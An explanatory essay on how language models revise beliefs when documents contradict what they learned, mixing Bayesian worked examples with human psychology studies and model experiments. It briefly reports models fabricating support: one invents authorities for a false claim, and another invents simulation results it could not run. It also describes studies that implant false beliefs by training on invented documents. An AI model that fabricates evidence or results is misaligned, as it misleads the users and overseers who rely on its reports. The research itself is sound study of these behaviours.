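Bayes' rule combines what an agent believed before a report with how strongly the report supports each possibility. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

> odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information about the claim.

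A single good report can overturn a belief that a model holds with 95% confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident that Lindqvist is still mayor, so the odds that she has a successor are 1 to 19. The model then reads a report of a successor. The chance of such a report is 90% if she has a successor and 2% if she doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 45. Multiplying the odds by 45 gives 45 to 19, so the probability of a successor is now 45 ÷ 64, or about 70%.

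Now suppose training has made the model discount reports in general, so that it treats the same report as only 3 times more likely to appear if it is true than if it is false. The odds become 3 to 19 and the probability of a successor about 0.14, so the model keeps naming Lindqvist. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly but underestimated the strength of the evidence.

Both calculations leave out the passage of time. If two years have gone by and the office has a 25% chance of changing hands each year, the probability that Lindqvist is still mayor is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.53, before the model reads anything. The same reports then have much more effect:

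| Probability of a successor after one report | Ratio of 45 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the passage of time | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Model allows for two years | 0.98 | 0.72 |

If two years have passed and the report's correct ratio is 45, the model should give the new answer a probability of 0.98. Either mistake alone lowers this to around 0.7, so the model still gives the new answer but with too little confidence. Both mistakes together lower it to 0.14, and the model gives the old answer. A developer who makes a model more sceptical of documents might therefore see little harm in tests on recent facts, then find that the model rejects true news once its training data is a year or two old.

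A newspaper's ratio can differ from 45 from story to story, because it depends on how often such a report would appear if the claim were false. The kind of story that hoaxers like to invent should get a lower ratio than an equally well-written story about a small-town mayor. A model trained on half-false passages, as in the Knowledgeable-R1 experiments, may learn a ratio that is too low for a careful newspaper.

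Weak evidence can add up. With a ratio of 3, and without allowing for time, one report gives a probability of 0.14, two independent reports give 0.32 and three give 0.59. Even a distrustful model should eventually change its answer if it adds each report to the earlier ones and didn't start out 100% confident. Starting at 100% sets the odds on a successor to zero, and multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero.

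### When the source itself is in doubt

So far the model has known how reliable its source is. Usually it has to estimate this too, and a report it finds unlikely is evidence about the source as well as about the claim. Suppose a source is truthful with probability 0.7, and otherwise picks its answer by tossing a coin. The model again starts at 0.95 for Lindqvist, and the source says that she has been replaced. There are three ways this could happen:

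| What might be going on | Probability |
|---|---|
| A truthful source, and Lindqvist has been replaced | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| A coin-tossing source that happens to be right | 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075 |
| A coin-tossing source that is wrong | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.1425 |

The total is 0.185. Lindqvist is still mayor only in the last case, so the model's probability that she is mayor falls from 0.95 to 0.1425 ÷ 0.185, or about 0.77. The source is truthful only in the first case, so the model's trust in it falls much further, from 0.7 to 0.035 ÷ 0.185, or about 0.19.

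It is reasonable to trust a source less after it makes an implausible claim, as anyone would with a stranger who said that the sun rises in the west. In this set-up, trust falls whenever the model thought the claim less likely than not, and it falls further the surer the model was. Stale confidence can therefore also make a model distrust an honest source. A model that ignored the two years would conclude that an honest newspaper was probably guessing. A model that allowed for them would start with a probability of 0.53 for Lindqvist, and the same report would lower its trust only from 0.70 to 0.68.

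A single source can't easily overcome this, but several independent ones can. Each report multiplies the odds on a successor by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. After three reports, the probability of a successor is about 0.91. Trust in each source also recovers to 0.75, higher than where it started, because three sources that were guessing would be unlikely to agree.

The outcome is very different if the model keeps one trust score for all web pages. It lowers the score after the first disagreement, then uses the lower score to judge the next page, even though that page comes from another publisher.

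| Contrary reports | Separate scores: successor | Separate scores: trust in each source | Shared score: successor | Shared score: trust in web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

With a shared score, each contrary report makes the next one count for less. Ten reports bring the probability of a successor only to 0.45, so the model would still name Lindqvist. The model lowered its trust in the first page only because a successor seemed unlikely. As more reports make a successor likelier, it should restore some of that trust, but it doesn't. Even if the pages were all truthful or all guessing, a full calculation would give about 0.51 after three reports, not 0.35.

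A model can make a similar mistake with one report. After lowering its trust in the source to 0.19, it might judge the same report again with that lower figure, starting from 0.95. It would then put Lindqvist at 0.93 instead of 0.77, because it would have counted its prior belief twice, first to discredit the source and then to dismiss the report.

This kind of reasoning becomes completely self-sealing if the model treats untruthful sources as liars, which always state the opposite of the truth, rather than as guessers. The first contrary report lowers the probability that Lindqvist is mayor to 0.89 and trust in web pages to 0.11. The model then treats the next page as probably false, so when that page also reports a successor, the probability for Lindqvist rises to about 0.985, and every further true report strengthens the mistaken belief.

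Judging a source by whether it agrees with one's own beliefs is therefore reasonable up to a point. It goes wrong when someone counts the resulting distrust twice against the same report or extends it to unrelated sources. The safest way to avoid these errors is to judge sources on questions that other evidence has settled, such as how often a newspaper's election results matched the official count.

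### Does knowledge entitle anyone to ignore evidence?

Someone might object that all this applies to beliefs, whereas a person who *knows* that Lindqvist is mayor has no need to listen to reports that she isn't. Saul Kripke had found an argument for this by 1972, although he didn't publish it until 2011. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, put a version of it into print, and philosophers call it the *dogmatism paradox*. Applied to Eastmere, it goes like this:

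1. I know that Lindqvist is mayor.
2. What I know is true, so I know that any evidence against it is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
4. So I should disregard any future evidence that Lindqvist isn't mayor.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion would permit anyone who knows something to ignore evidence against it. According to Borges (2015), Kripke wanted to discredit the view that knowing something requires ruling out every possibility incompatible with it. Borges replies that the argument for dogmatism fails even if that view is right. A sceptic can use the paradox to argue that nobody knows anything, since knowledge would permit people to ignore contrary evidence and nothing can permit that. Baumann, in *Knowledge and Dogmatism*, rejects the sceptic's first premise and argues that no amount of knowledge permits anyone to ignore evidence.

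Harman's own reply, the best known, is that the argument works only if a person who knows something now will still know it after contrary evidence arrives. But new evidence can destroy knowledge by removing the justification for a belief, even a true one. The person then no longer knows that the evidence is misleading, and so has no grounds for disregarding it.

With the earlier numbers, the model can be about 95% sure before reading anything that "if a report of a successor appears, it will be misleading", mostly because it doesn't expect such a report. Once the report arrives, with its ratio of 45, the probability that it is misleading is only 30%. If the model had decided in advance to ignore contrary reports because they would probably be misleading, it would ignore reports that are probably accurate.

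The reply works less well when the evidence is weak. After one vague rumour, the person might still know that Lindqvist is mayor, and so still seem entitled to ignore the rumour. But someone who ignores each weak report for this reason never notices when the reports add up. Three reports, each with a ratio of 3, are enough to make it more likely than not that Lindqvist has a successor. A person can reasonably decide that a rumour isn't worth investigating, but should still remember it.

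Even if knowledge did permit dogmatism, people can act only on what they *think* they know, and they are sometimes wrong about that. In practice, a rule of ignoring evidence against what one knows would protect mistaken beliefs too.

Some evidence deserves quick dismissal, but the justification must come from knowing how the evidence was produced, not merely from being certain of the opposite. For example, a good conjuring trick looks the same whether or not rabbits can appear in empty hats, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the audience doesn't need to reconsider whether rabbits can do this.

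### Does holding a belief count in its favour?

*Epistemic conservatism* makes a milder claim than the dogmatism paradox. It holds that already believing something gives a person some reason to keep believing it, at least until better reasons appear. The idea has practical appeal because changing one's mind takes effort and gains nothing without a good reason. It also explains why people can reasonably keep beliefs whose evidence they have forgotten. Many people, for example, believe that E = mc² but could no longer say where they learned it.

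Language models can't trace most of what they know to a source, because their weights don't reliably record where each fact came from. A model that dropped every belief it couldn't trace would have few left. Being unable to remember a source is therefore a poor reason for a model to doubt that Lindqvist was elected.

The philosopher Richard Feldman objects to conservatism with the case of a detective who has equally good evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that only one of them did it. If the detective found the evidence against Lefty first, and so came to believe Lefty was guilty, conservatism seems to allow that belief to stand. But the order in which evidence turns up has nothing to do with who committed the crime. Defenders such as Kevin McCain answer that the equally good evidence against Righty defeats the earlier belief, provided that Righty's guilt also fits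 the rest of what the detective believes. The detective should then suspend judgement.

That answer is sensible, but it means conservatism offers little guidance when evidence really conflicts. Bayes' rule gives a similar result because the order in which likelihood ratios are multiplied doesn't affect the final probability. Training data isn't more credible than a document in the model's context just because it came first. If the training data was good, the starting probability already reflects this, so a bonus for the model's existing beliefs would count the same evidence twice.

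### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared models' changes of belief with those that Bayes' rule requires. They tested models that had only been through pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. In one example, they compare the probabilities a model gives William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as the next words after "My favourite author is", before and after adding that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They use the probability the model gives that preference when the favourite author is Shakespeare, and when it is Austen, to calculate how far the odds should move, and then measure how far they do.

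Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, larger models came closer to Bayes' rule. The correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But correlation doesn't show whether the changes are large enough, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. On a logarithmic scale, every model moved too little on average, and even the Qwen model moved only 0.48 times as far as it should have. If the same shortfall applied to the Eastmere report with a ratio of 45, the probability of a successor would reach about 0.25 instead of 0.70.

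This agrees with Atwell and colleagues' finding that some models revise their beliefs too little. It also suggests that this can happen before anyone trains the models to resist users, although Imran and colleagues can't say why. The shortfall was larger when the evidence was an unlikely piece of text, so it may partly reflect how the researchers measured belief. They also caution against applying the results to larger models or models with further training.

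In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. Correct supporting evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. False evidence lowered accuracy but often had little effect on confidence. On a set of arithmetic problems, it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 8% to 2% while the model's stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions from 67% to 53%. The models stated more confidence when the evidence came from a more credible source, but their answers weren't always more accurate.

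These results are harder to interpret than they look because the reported confidence is in whatever answer the model gives. If false evidence leads the model to switch answers, the figures before and after refer to different claims. High confidence in a new, wrong answer may mean that the model believed the evidence, which would be gullibility rather than a failure to update.

Both studies used models that are now old. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer ones and found that the result depends heavily on whether a model can reason at length before it answers. They first checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent. A model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. This guaranteed loss is known as a *Dutch book*. When the researchers asked related questions in separate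 conversations, they could usually construct such bets. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in only 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in 1 of 30.

Filbry and colleagues then built a simulated laboratory with invented proteins, so that models couldn't rely on anything they had memorised. A model chose experiments, saw the results and stated how probable each of eight protein types was. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer in the simple version, and one matched the Bayesian agent throughout. In a harder version that no formula could solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but invented the results of simulations it couldn't run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation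 and got close to the right answer. Other researchers have tried to improve models' updating with strict external software or further training, but Filbry and colleagues suggest that models that can reason may no longer need the software.

So current models can apply Bayes' rule well when they have time to reason. But in the simulated laboratory, the researchers gave the models the starting probabilities and the exact reliability of each experiment. A model has to estimate for itself how likely Lindqvist was to leave office and how often the local newspaper is wrong, and good reasoning can't make up for a bad estimate of either.

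## Beliefs that outlive their evidence, in people and in models

Suppose a newspaper report raises a model's probability that Lindqvist has a successor from 5% to 70%. The newspaper then admits that its reporter made the story up without knowing anything about Eastmere. The reporter was equally likely to invent it whoever was mayor, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should return to 5%. People often don't return all the way to their earlier estimate. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*, keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

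Telling people that all the evidence for a new belief was fictional is an unusually clear test of whether beliefs outlive their evidence, because people should then return to what they thought before. It is hard to say how far a good argument against a belief should move them.

### The debriefing experiments

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The experimenters then debriefed them, explaining that the scores were random and fixed in advance. According to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, the participants understood and accepted this. The false scores still strongly influenced how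 they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future.

People who received low scores went on thinking badly of themselves, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, observers watched the participants receive their scores and then heard the debriefing. Ross and colleagues found that the observers' impressions persisted too, even though the scores weren't their own. A fuller "process" debriefing, which also described how false impressions can persist, generally removed the effect on participants' views of themselves.

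Anderson and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens with general theories about the world. They recruited 70 Stanford undergraduates and gave 60 of them case histories of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the 60, the successful man took risks and the unsuccessful one avoided them. The other half read the reverse. All 60 wrote an explanation of the pattern, and most then learned that the researchers had invented it and didn't know the true relationship. The other ten students read no cases and served as controls.

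The researchers asked everyone to predict how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. The control group expected the successful ones to choose it 19 percentage points more often. Even after debriefing, students who had read about an invented successful risk-taker put the difference at 32 points, and those who had read about an invented successful cautious man put it at −6, so the invented cases were still influencing their predictions.

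A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing an explanation made the theory harder to give up. The figures are again the predicted difference in risky choices, in percentage points.

| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| Debriefing after writing an explanation | 37 | −31 | 68 |
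| Debriefing, no explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

Debriefing removed more than half of the difference between the groups when students had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth when they had. Each group had only ten students, and the effect of explaining was not statistically significant on one of the three measures. The experiment also had no group that wrote explanations and skipped the debriefing, so explaining may have strengthened students' belief in the theory before the debriefing as well as protecting it afterwards.

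Anderson and colleagues propose that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A resident of Eastmere might read that Osei won and reason that voters must have been angry about the closure of the local hospital. If the newspaper then withdraws its report, the hospital is still closed and the voters may still be angry, so an Osei victory still seems likely. But the resident built that explanation to fit the reported result, and would have found an equally good one for a Lindqvist victory. In the first experiment, students who wrote down a general principle, such as the need to brave danger in a burning building, held on to their theory more than students who only restated the two cases. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

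This is sometimes reasonable. A worthless example can draw attention to a real cause, or remind someone of better evidence that they had neglected. The logicians' belief base would allow this, since it keeps a belief that has independent support. But the two groups of students came to hold opposite theories, which can't both be right. One student even warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

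Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people to think of reasons why the opposite might be true, but they did not test this remedy in these experiments.

### Retracted news

People can also remember a correction and still reason as if the original claim were true. Johnson and Seifert (1994) named this the *continued influence effect* in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. In their best-known experiment, American students read messages about a warehouse fire. Some read that a closet there held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Others were told from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the account about equally well, but those who had read about the paint and gas referred to them more when explaining the fire, a large difference of 1.52 standard deviations.

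Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants read the false claim in the sixth of 15 messages, and the police corrected it in the thirteenth. They then answered six questions, such as where the explosions probably happened, by dividing ten points among four possible answers to each. Those who had read the false claim gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the size of the original, and with so few people its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Laurent and colleagues note that the wider literature generally finds a small effect.

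The control group's 15.8 points matter because nobody had told those participants about any paint or gas, and a storage closet is a sensible guess for where an explosion started. Laurent and colleagues also discuss two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read the correction without the earlier claim. The correction said that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas was empty. This control group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the claim first. The correction may have worked, or just mentioning the idea may have been enough to influence people, but the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

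One theory is that the false claim stays in memory and comes to mind automatically, while the correction takes effort to recall. Another is that people find it hard to undo all the conclusions they have drawn from a false claim. If so, a quick correction should work better than a late one because readers have had less time to draw conclusions. Johnson and Seifert found no such advantage. Whether the false claim supplied a cause mattered more. In related experiments, they found that people kept using discredited information when it helped explain the event, but not when the account mentioned the same information only in passing.

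This suggests that "the closet was empty" works poorly as a correction because it removes the only available explanation of the fire without supplying another. Johnson and Seifert could reduce the effect by supplying another cause, and Laurent and colleagues suggest arson as an example. Repeating the correction also helps. A warning that explains the continued influence effect in detail before people read the account can also reduce it, but some influence remains, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010).

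### Do corrections make false beliefs stronger?

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections sometimes make people believe a false claim more strongly. They gave people mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. This *backfire effect* became famous, and many people took it to mean that fact-checking is useless or harmful.

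Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections with more than 10,000 people on 52 issues, including the kinds of political issue where a backfire seemed most likely, and none of the corrections backfired. In a 2020 review, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer found that studies had widely failed to replicate the effect and that it didn't appear consistently in any group of people. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that other causes probably explain why false political beliefs last.

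The continued influence effect differs from a backfire because corrections in the typical experiment partly work. Laurent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy in which corrections moderately reduced belief in false claims. Even in the firefighter experiments, debriefing moved people in the right direction. So the human evidence gives developers no reason to expect that correcting a mistaken model will entrench its mistake.

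### Withdrawing evidence from models

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) ran a similar test on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A model first answers a question from some evidence, then the user withdraws part of that evidence and asks the question again. The whole conversation, including the model's first answer, stays in the context.

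In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The user says candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement. If the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, the answer should still be B, who has the highest score. If A's score is higher than B's, the answer should change to A. A model that always keeps its answer or always changes it will get at least one version wrong.

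Park and colleagues also adapted three existing test sets, one about tracking events and two about logical inference. They scored both immediate answers and answers given after brief written reasoning. The table shows average accuracy across the ten models.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, immediate | Should stay, reasoning | Should change, immediate | Should change, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
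| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 47% | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76% | 65% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63% | 31% | 54% | 81% | 81% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 53% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 58% |

Except on bAbI, the models did worse when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. They dropped answers that still had some support, which is almost the reverse of belief perseverance, where people kept a theory that had lost all its support. On FOLIO, immediate answers were more accurate after a withdrawal that called for a change (81%) than before it (63%). One would expect this if the models tend to change their answer after any withdrawal, because changing is correct in those cases.

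Some models apparently treat the withdrawal of a reason for an answer as evidence against that answer. If a user says that a candidate has priority and then withdraws the statement, a model may exclude that candidate and compare only the others. This confuses AGM's contraction, which removes a claim, with accepting the claim's opposite. In the Eastmere example, a model might have learned of Osei's victory from both a newspaper and the official results. If the newspaper retracts its article over an unrelated error, the model should still name Osei. A model that drops the answer along with the article could respond to the correction by going back to its stale answer, Lindqvist.

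Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B kept a correct answer only 17% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 91% of the time and correctly changed its answer in 97% of the cases that required it. All ten models are small by late-2026 standards and reasoned only briefly. Even so, reasoning raised accuracy in every task where the answer should stay the same, so models that reason at length may do much better.

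Telling the models to check the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3 points when the answer should stay, compared with 1 point for a general request to be accurate. Further training helped much more. After training on examples of both kinds, five models improved by an average of 32 to 53 points on cases from the same task where the answer should stay, and their average accuracy also rose on cases where it should change. But models trained only on the candidate task improved by 2 to 6 points on cases in the other three tasks where the answer should stay. They may have learned the patterns of that task more than a general ability to reconsider.

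Park and colleagues also blocked parts of the models' *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier words, so that the last word of the input could not draw directly on selected parts of the conversation. On the candidate task, when the answer should stay, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12 points, while blocking the model's first answer raised it by about 1 point. So the models' answers on this task depended more on the evidence than on what they had said before. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern, and information could still have reached the last word by other routes. The researchers also added signals to the models' activations to encourage reassessment. This sometimes improved results both when the answer should stay and when it should change, and sometimes improved one while harming the other. Park and colleagues conclude that the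 mechanism remains an open question.

### Which human causes could apply to models?

Park and colleagues used puzzles whose answers the models could learn only from the context. A stale belief about a mayor, however, is stored in the model's weights, and with beliefs of this kind models look more like the people in the debriefing experiments.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 invented documents that treated one false claim as true. They then asked each model about the claim, asked whether it was sure, and told it that authoritative sources disagreed. Claims learned in training survived this challenge better than claims placed only in a model's prompt, even when that model had been trained to believe its prompt.

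The challenge was weaker than a debriefing, though, because the user never showed the model those sources or revealed that its training documents were fabricated. Developers also want a model to hold firm against an unsupported challenge when it is right, and a model may have no internal sign that it is wrong. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that estimates which words a model's activations point towards. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when a model processed one it had learned in training.

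Such internal states affect whether a model corrects itself. In experiments reported in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers altered a model's activations to strengthen or weaken its belief that its own answer was true. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped right after its answer, without checking it, 74% of the time. This rose to 99% when the researchers strengthened the belief and fell to almost zero when they weakened it. A model would therefore be unlikely to recheck a stale belief that its activations represent as true.

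A model's weights don't reliably record the source of a claim, and the source may make little difference even during training. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply training implants claims in models, found that this depended a good deal on whether the training documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, and much less on which people or institutions made it. However, earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models can learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable. If a model absorbs a claim without giving much weight to its source, later evidence that the source was a fraud may do little to dislodge the claim. Human memory has a similar weakness, but this explanation doesn't depend on that similarity.

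*Self-image* is the least convincing of the proposed parallels. Even people can hold on to a false impression without it, since observers kept theirs too. Models do sometimes stick to an answer because it is their own, or at least because they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice attributed to a fictitious second model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when the researchers had hidden it.

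Part of that gap is chance, because a model that can't see its first answer may pick a different one the second time for no reason. But seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence, although that answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. A simpler possibility is that models learn from text in which speakers usually stand by what they have just said. Neither explanation requires the model to have a self-image to protect. Although the models tended to keep answers they could see, they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

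*Selective memory* is more likely to have a counterpart in models, but only in their weights. When a claim and its retraction are both in the context, the model can read the retraction in full and doesn't have to recall it. In training data, a false or outdated claim may appear in thousands of documents and its correction in a handful. The model could then produce the common version more readily, much as a person remembers a familiar falsehood before its correction. *Believe It or Not* found that agreement between documents is important for getting a claim into the weights, which is consistent with this, but the finding doesn't show how a later retraction affects that claim.

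*Generated explanations* are the most interesting case because models produce them so easily. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models, given a false claim, invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Such an explanation stays in the conversation's context after the user withdraws the original evidence and could keep supporting the conclusion, as the students' explanations did. But this doesn't show that invented support makes a claim harder to give up. The experiments of Park and colleagues don't test this, because their models always gave the first answer without writing any reasoning.

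The firefighter experiment would be easy to adapt to models. A researcher could give copies of a model the same invented report of Osei's victory, have half of them explain why he won, and then tell all of them that the report was fabricated. If explanations work in models as they seem to in people, the copies that explained his victory should remain more confident than the others that he is mayor. Asking again after deleting the explanations from the context would show whether the text itself was responsible.

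## What models do when a document contradicts their memory

Retractions are a special case, because in an ordinary knowledge conflict nobody has withdrawn the document that contradicts the model. Early experiments on ordinary conflicts seemed to disagree. In 2021 models kept to the answers they had memorised, but two years later they accepted almost any well-written passage. Differences between the experiments explain much of this discrepancy, but most of the experiments used only false documents.

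### How to stage a knowledge conflict

A typical experiment has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any document and record its answer.
2. Write a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Put the passage in the context, ask again, and record whether the model gives its remembered answer, the passage's answer or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the outcome in a score that later researchers also use, the *memorization ratio*:

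> memorization ratio = remembered answers ÷ (remembered answers + passage's answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives its remembered answer 20 times, the passage's answer 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%. The ratio leaves out the 30 other answers, so it doesn't show how often the conflict led the model to give neither the remembered answer nor the passage's.

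The first step, finding out what a model remembers, needs care because its answer may be only a guess. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models to write a supporting passage for each answer. They then showed each model its own passage and dropped every question on which it changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, ChatGPT changed about 5% of its answers and Vicuna-33B about 17%. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that a model's weights can hold a newer fact as well as the outdated one it prefers, so even a stable answer doesn't show everything the model has stored.

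### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, an early language model they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. They made their false passages by replacing the answer with another name of the same kind. In one example, the altered passage said the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered Germany. The model gave its remembered answer up to 20% of the time when trained on general-knowledge questions, and up to 75% of the time when trained on questions about news articles.

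Much of this reliance on memory came from repeated training on the same answers. The general-knowledge model had a memorization ratio of 27% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training questions, compared with 1.5% on the rest. Models also relied more on memory if their training passages had been less relevant, presumably because reading those passages hadn't helped much. Adding name-swapped passages to the training cut the 27% ratio to about 2% and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions with unaltered passages by 4 to 7 points. But every swapped passage was false, so this training also rewards a model for accepting false documents.

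When someone swaps a name in an article, the other details still fit the original name. If Daniel Osei's name replaced Marta Lindqvist's in an article about her, it might say that Daniel Osei, the first woman to lead Eastmere, grew up on her family's dairy farm. A careful reader would suspect a mistake. When Xie and colleagues swapped names this way, one passage gave London as the US capital but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington.

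They then had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. In one, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and an official website as supporting evidence. The same models that had resisted swapped names usually accepted passages like this. When ChatGPT was given two passages that contradicted its memory, it kept its remembered answer only 3.7% of the time. Across the eight models, that rate ranged from 2% to 16% on PopQA. Some of these refusals don't show undue reliance on memory, since 34 of the 50 that Xie and colleagues checked by hand involved ambiguous passages, leading questions or common sense that no passage could plausibly overturn.

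Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of passage on the same models, so their comparison is good evidence that coherence matters. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found something similar in 31 models. When they replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Extra length can't fully explain this, because unrelated prose about plant cells had a comparable effect on models in the Pythia family but often had the opposite effect on others.

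The 96% figure mixes justified updating with gullibility in unknown proportions, because Xie and colleagues pooled cases in which the contradicting passage was correct with cases in which it was false. Answering from memory, ChatGPT got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right (44% and 45%). When its answer was wrong, the contradicting passage supported the correct one. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

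### When context wins and when memory wins

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing different situations, or regimes. If a model sees a single document and hasn't yet said anything on the subject, the quality of the document matters most. If the model has both its own answer and a contrary document to weigh, how well it knows the fact matters most. Instructions about which source to use can override both factors. On this account, Longpre and Xie both studied the single-document case and got different results because their documents differed in coherence.

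Jeripity Venkata tried all three situations on five models with questions from PopQA. Each document was a single sentence giving a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. To include the model's own answer, he put it in the conversation as an earlier reply, then sent a message saying that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

| Model | Document alone | Own answer first | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
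|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The first column applies to a search assistant that reads an article before it answers. It would nearly always name Osei as mayor, whether or not the article was true. If it had already told the user that Lindqvist was mayor, the same article would be somewhat less likely to change its answer. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models keep an answer more often when they can see it. Part of DeepSeek's large drop comes from hedging, since about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

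However, the second column doesn't isolate the effect of having answered first, because the message also warned the model that the new source disagreed. In another version, the user reported the model's earlier answer without that warning, and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time, the same as with the document alone. But that version also removed the model's own reply from the conversation, so either change could explain the difference. Similarly, the instruction to use its own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors, which also gave the model a reason to distrust it.

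The experiment also didn't test coherence, because every document was a single sentence. It does suggest that a false claim can persuade a model without being eloquent. A single sentence has no supporting detail, but it also contains nothing that points back to the old answer, which may be enough for the model to accept it.

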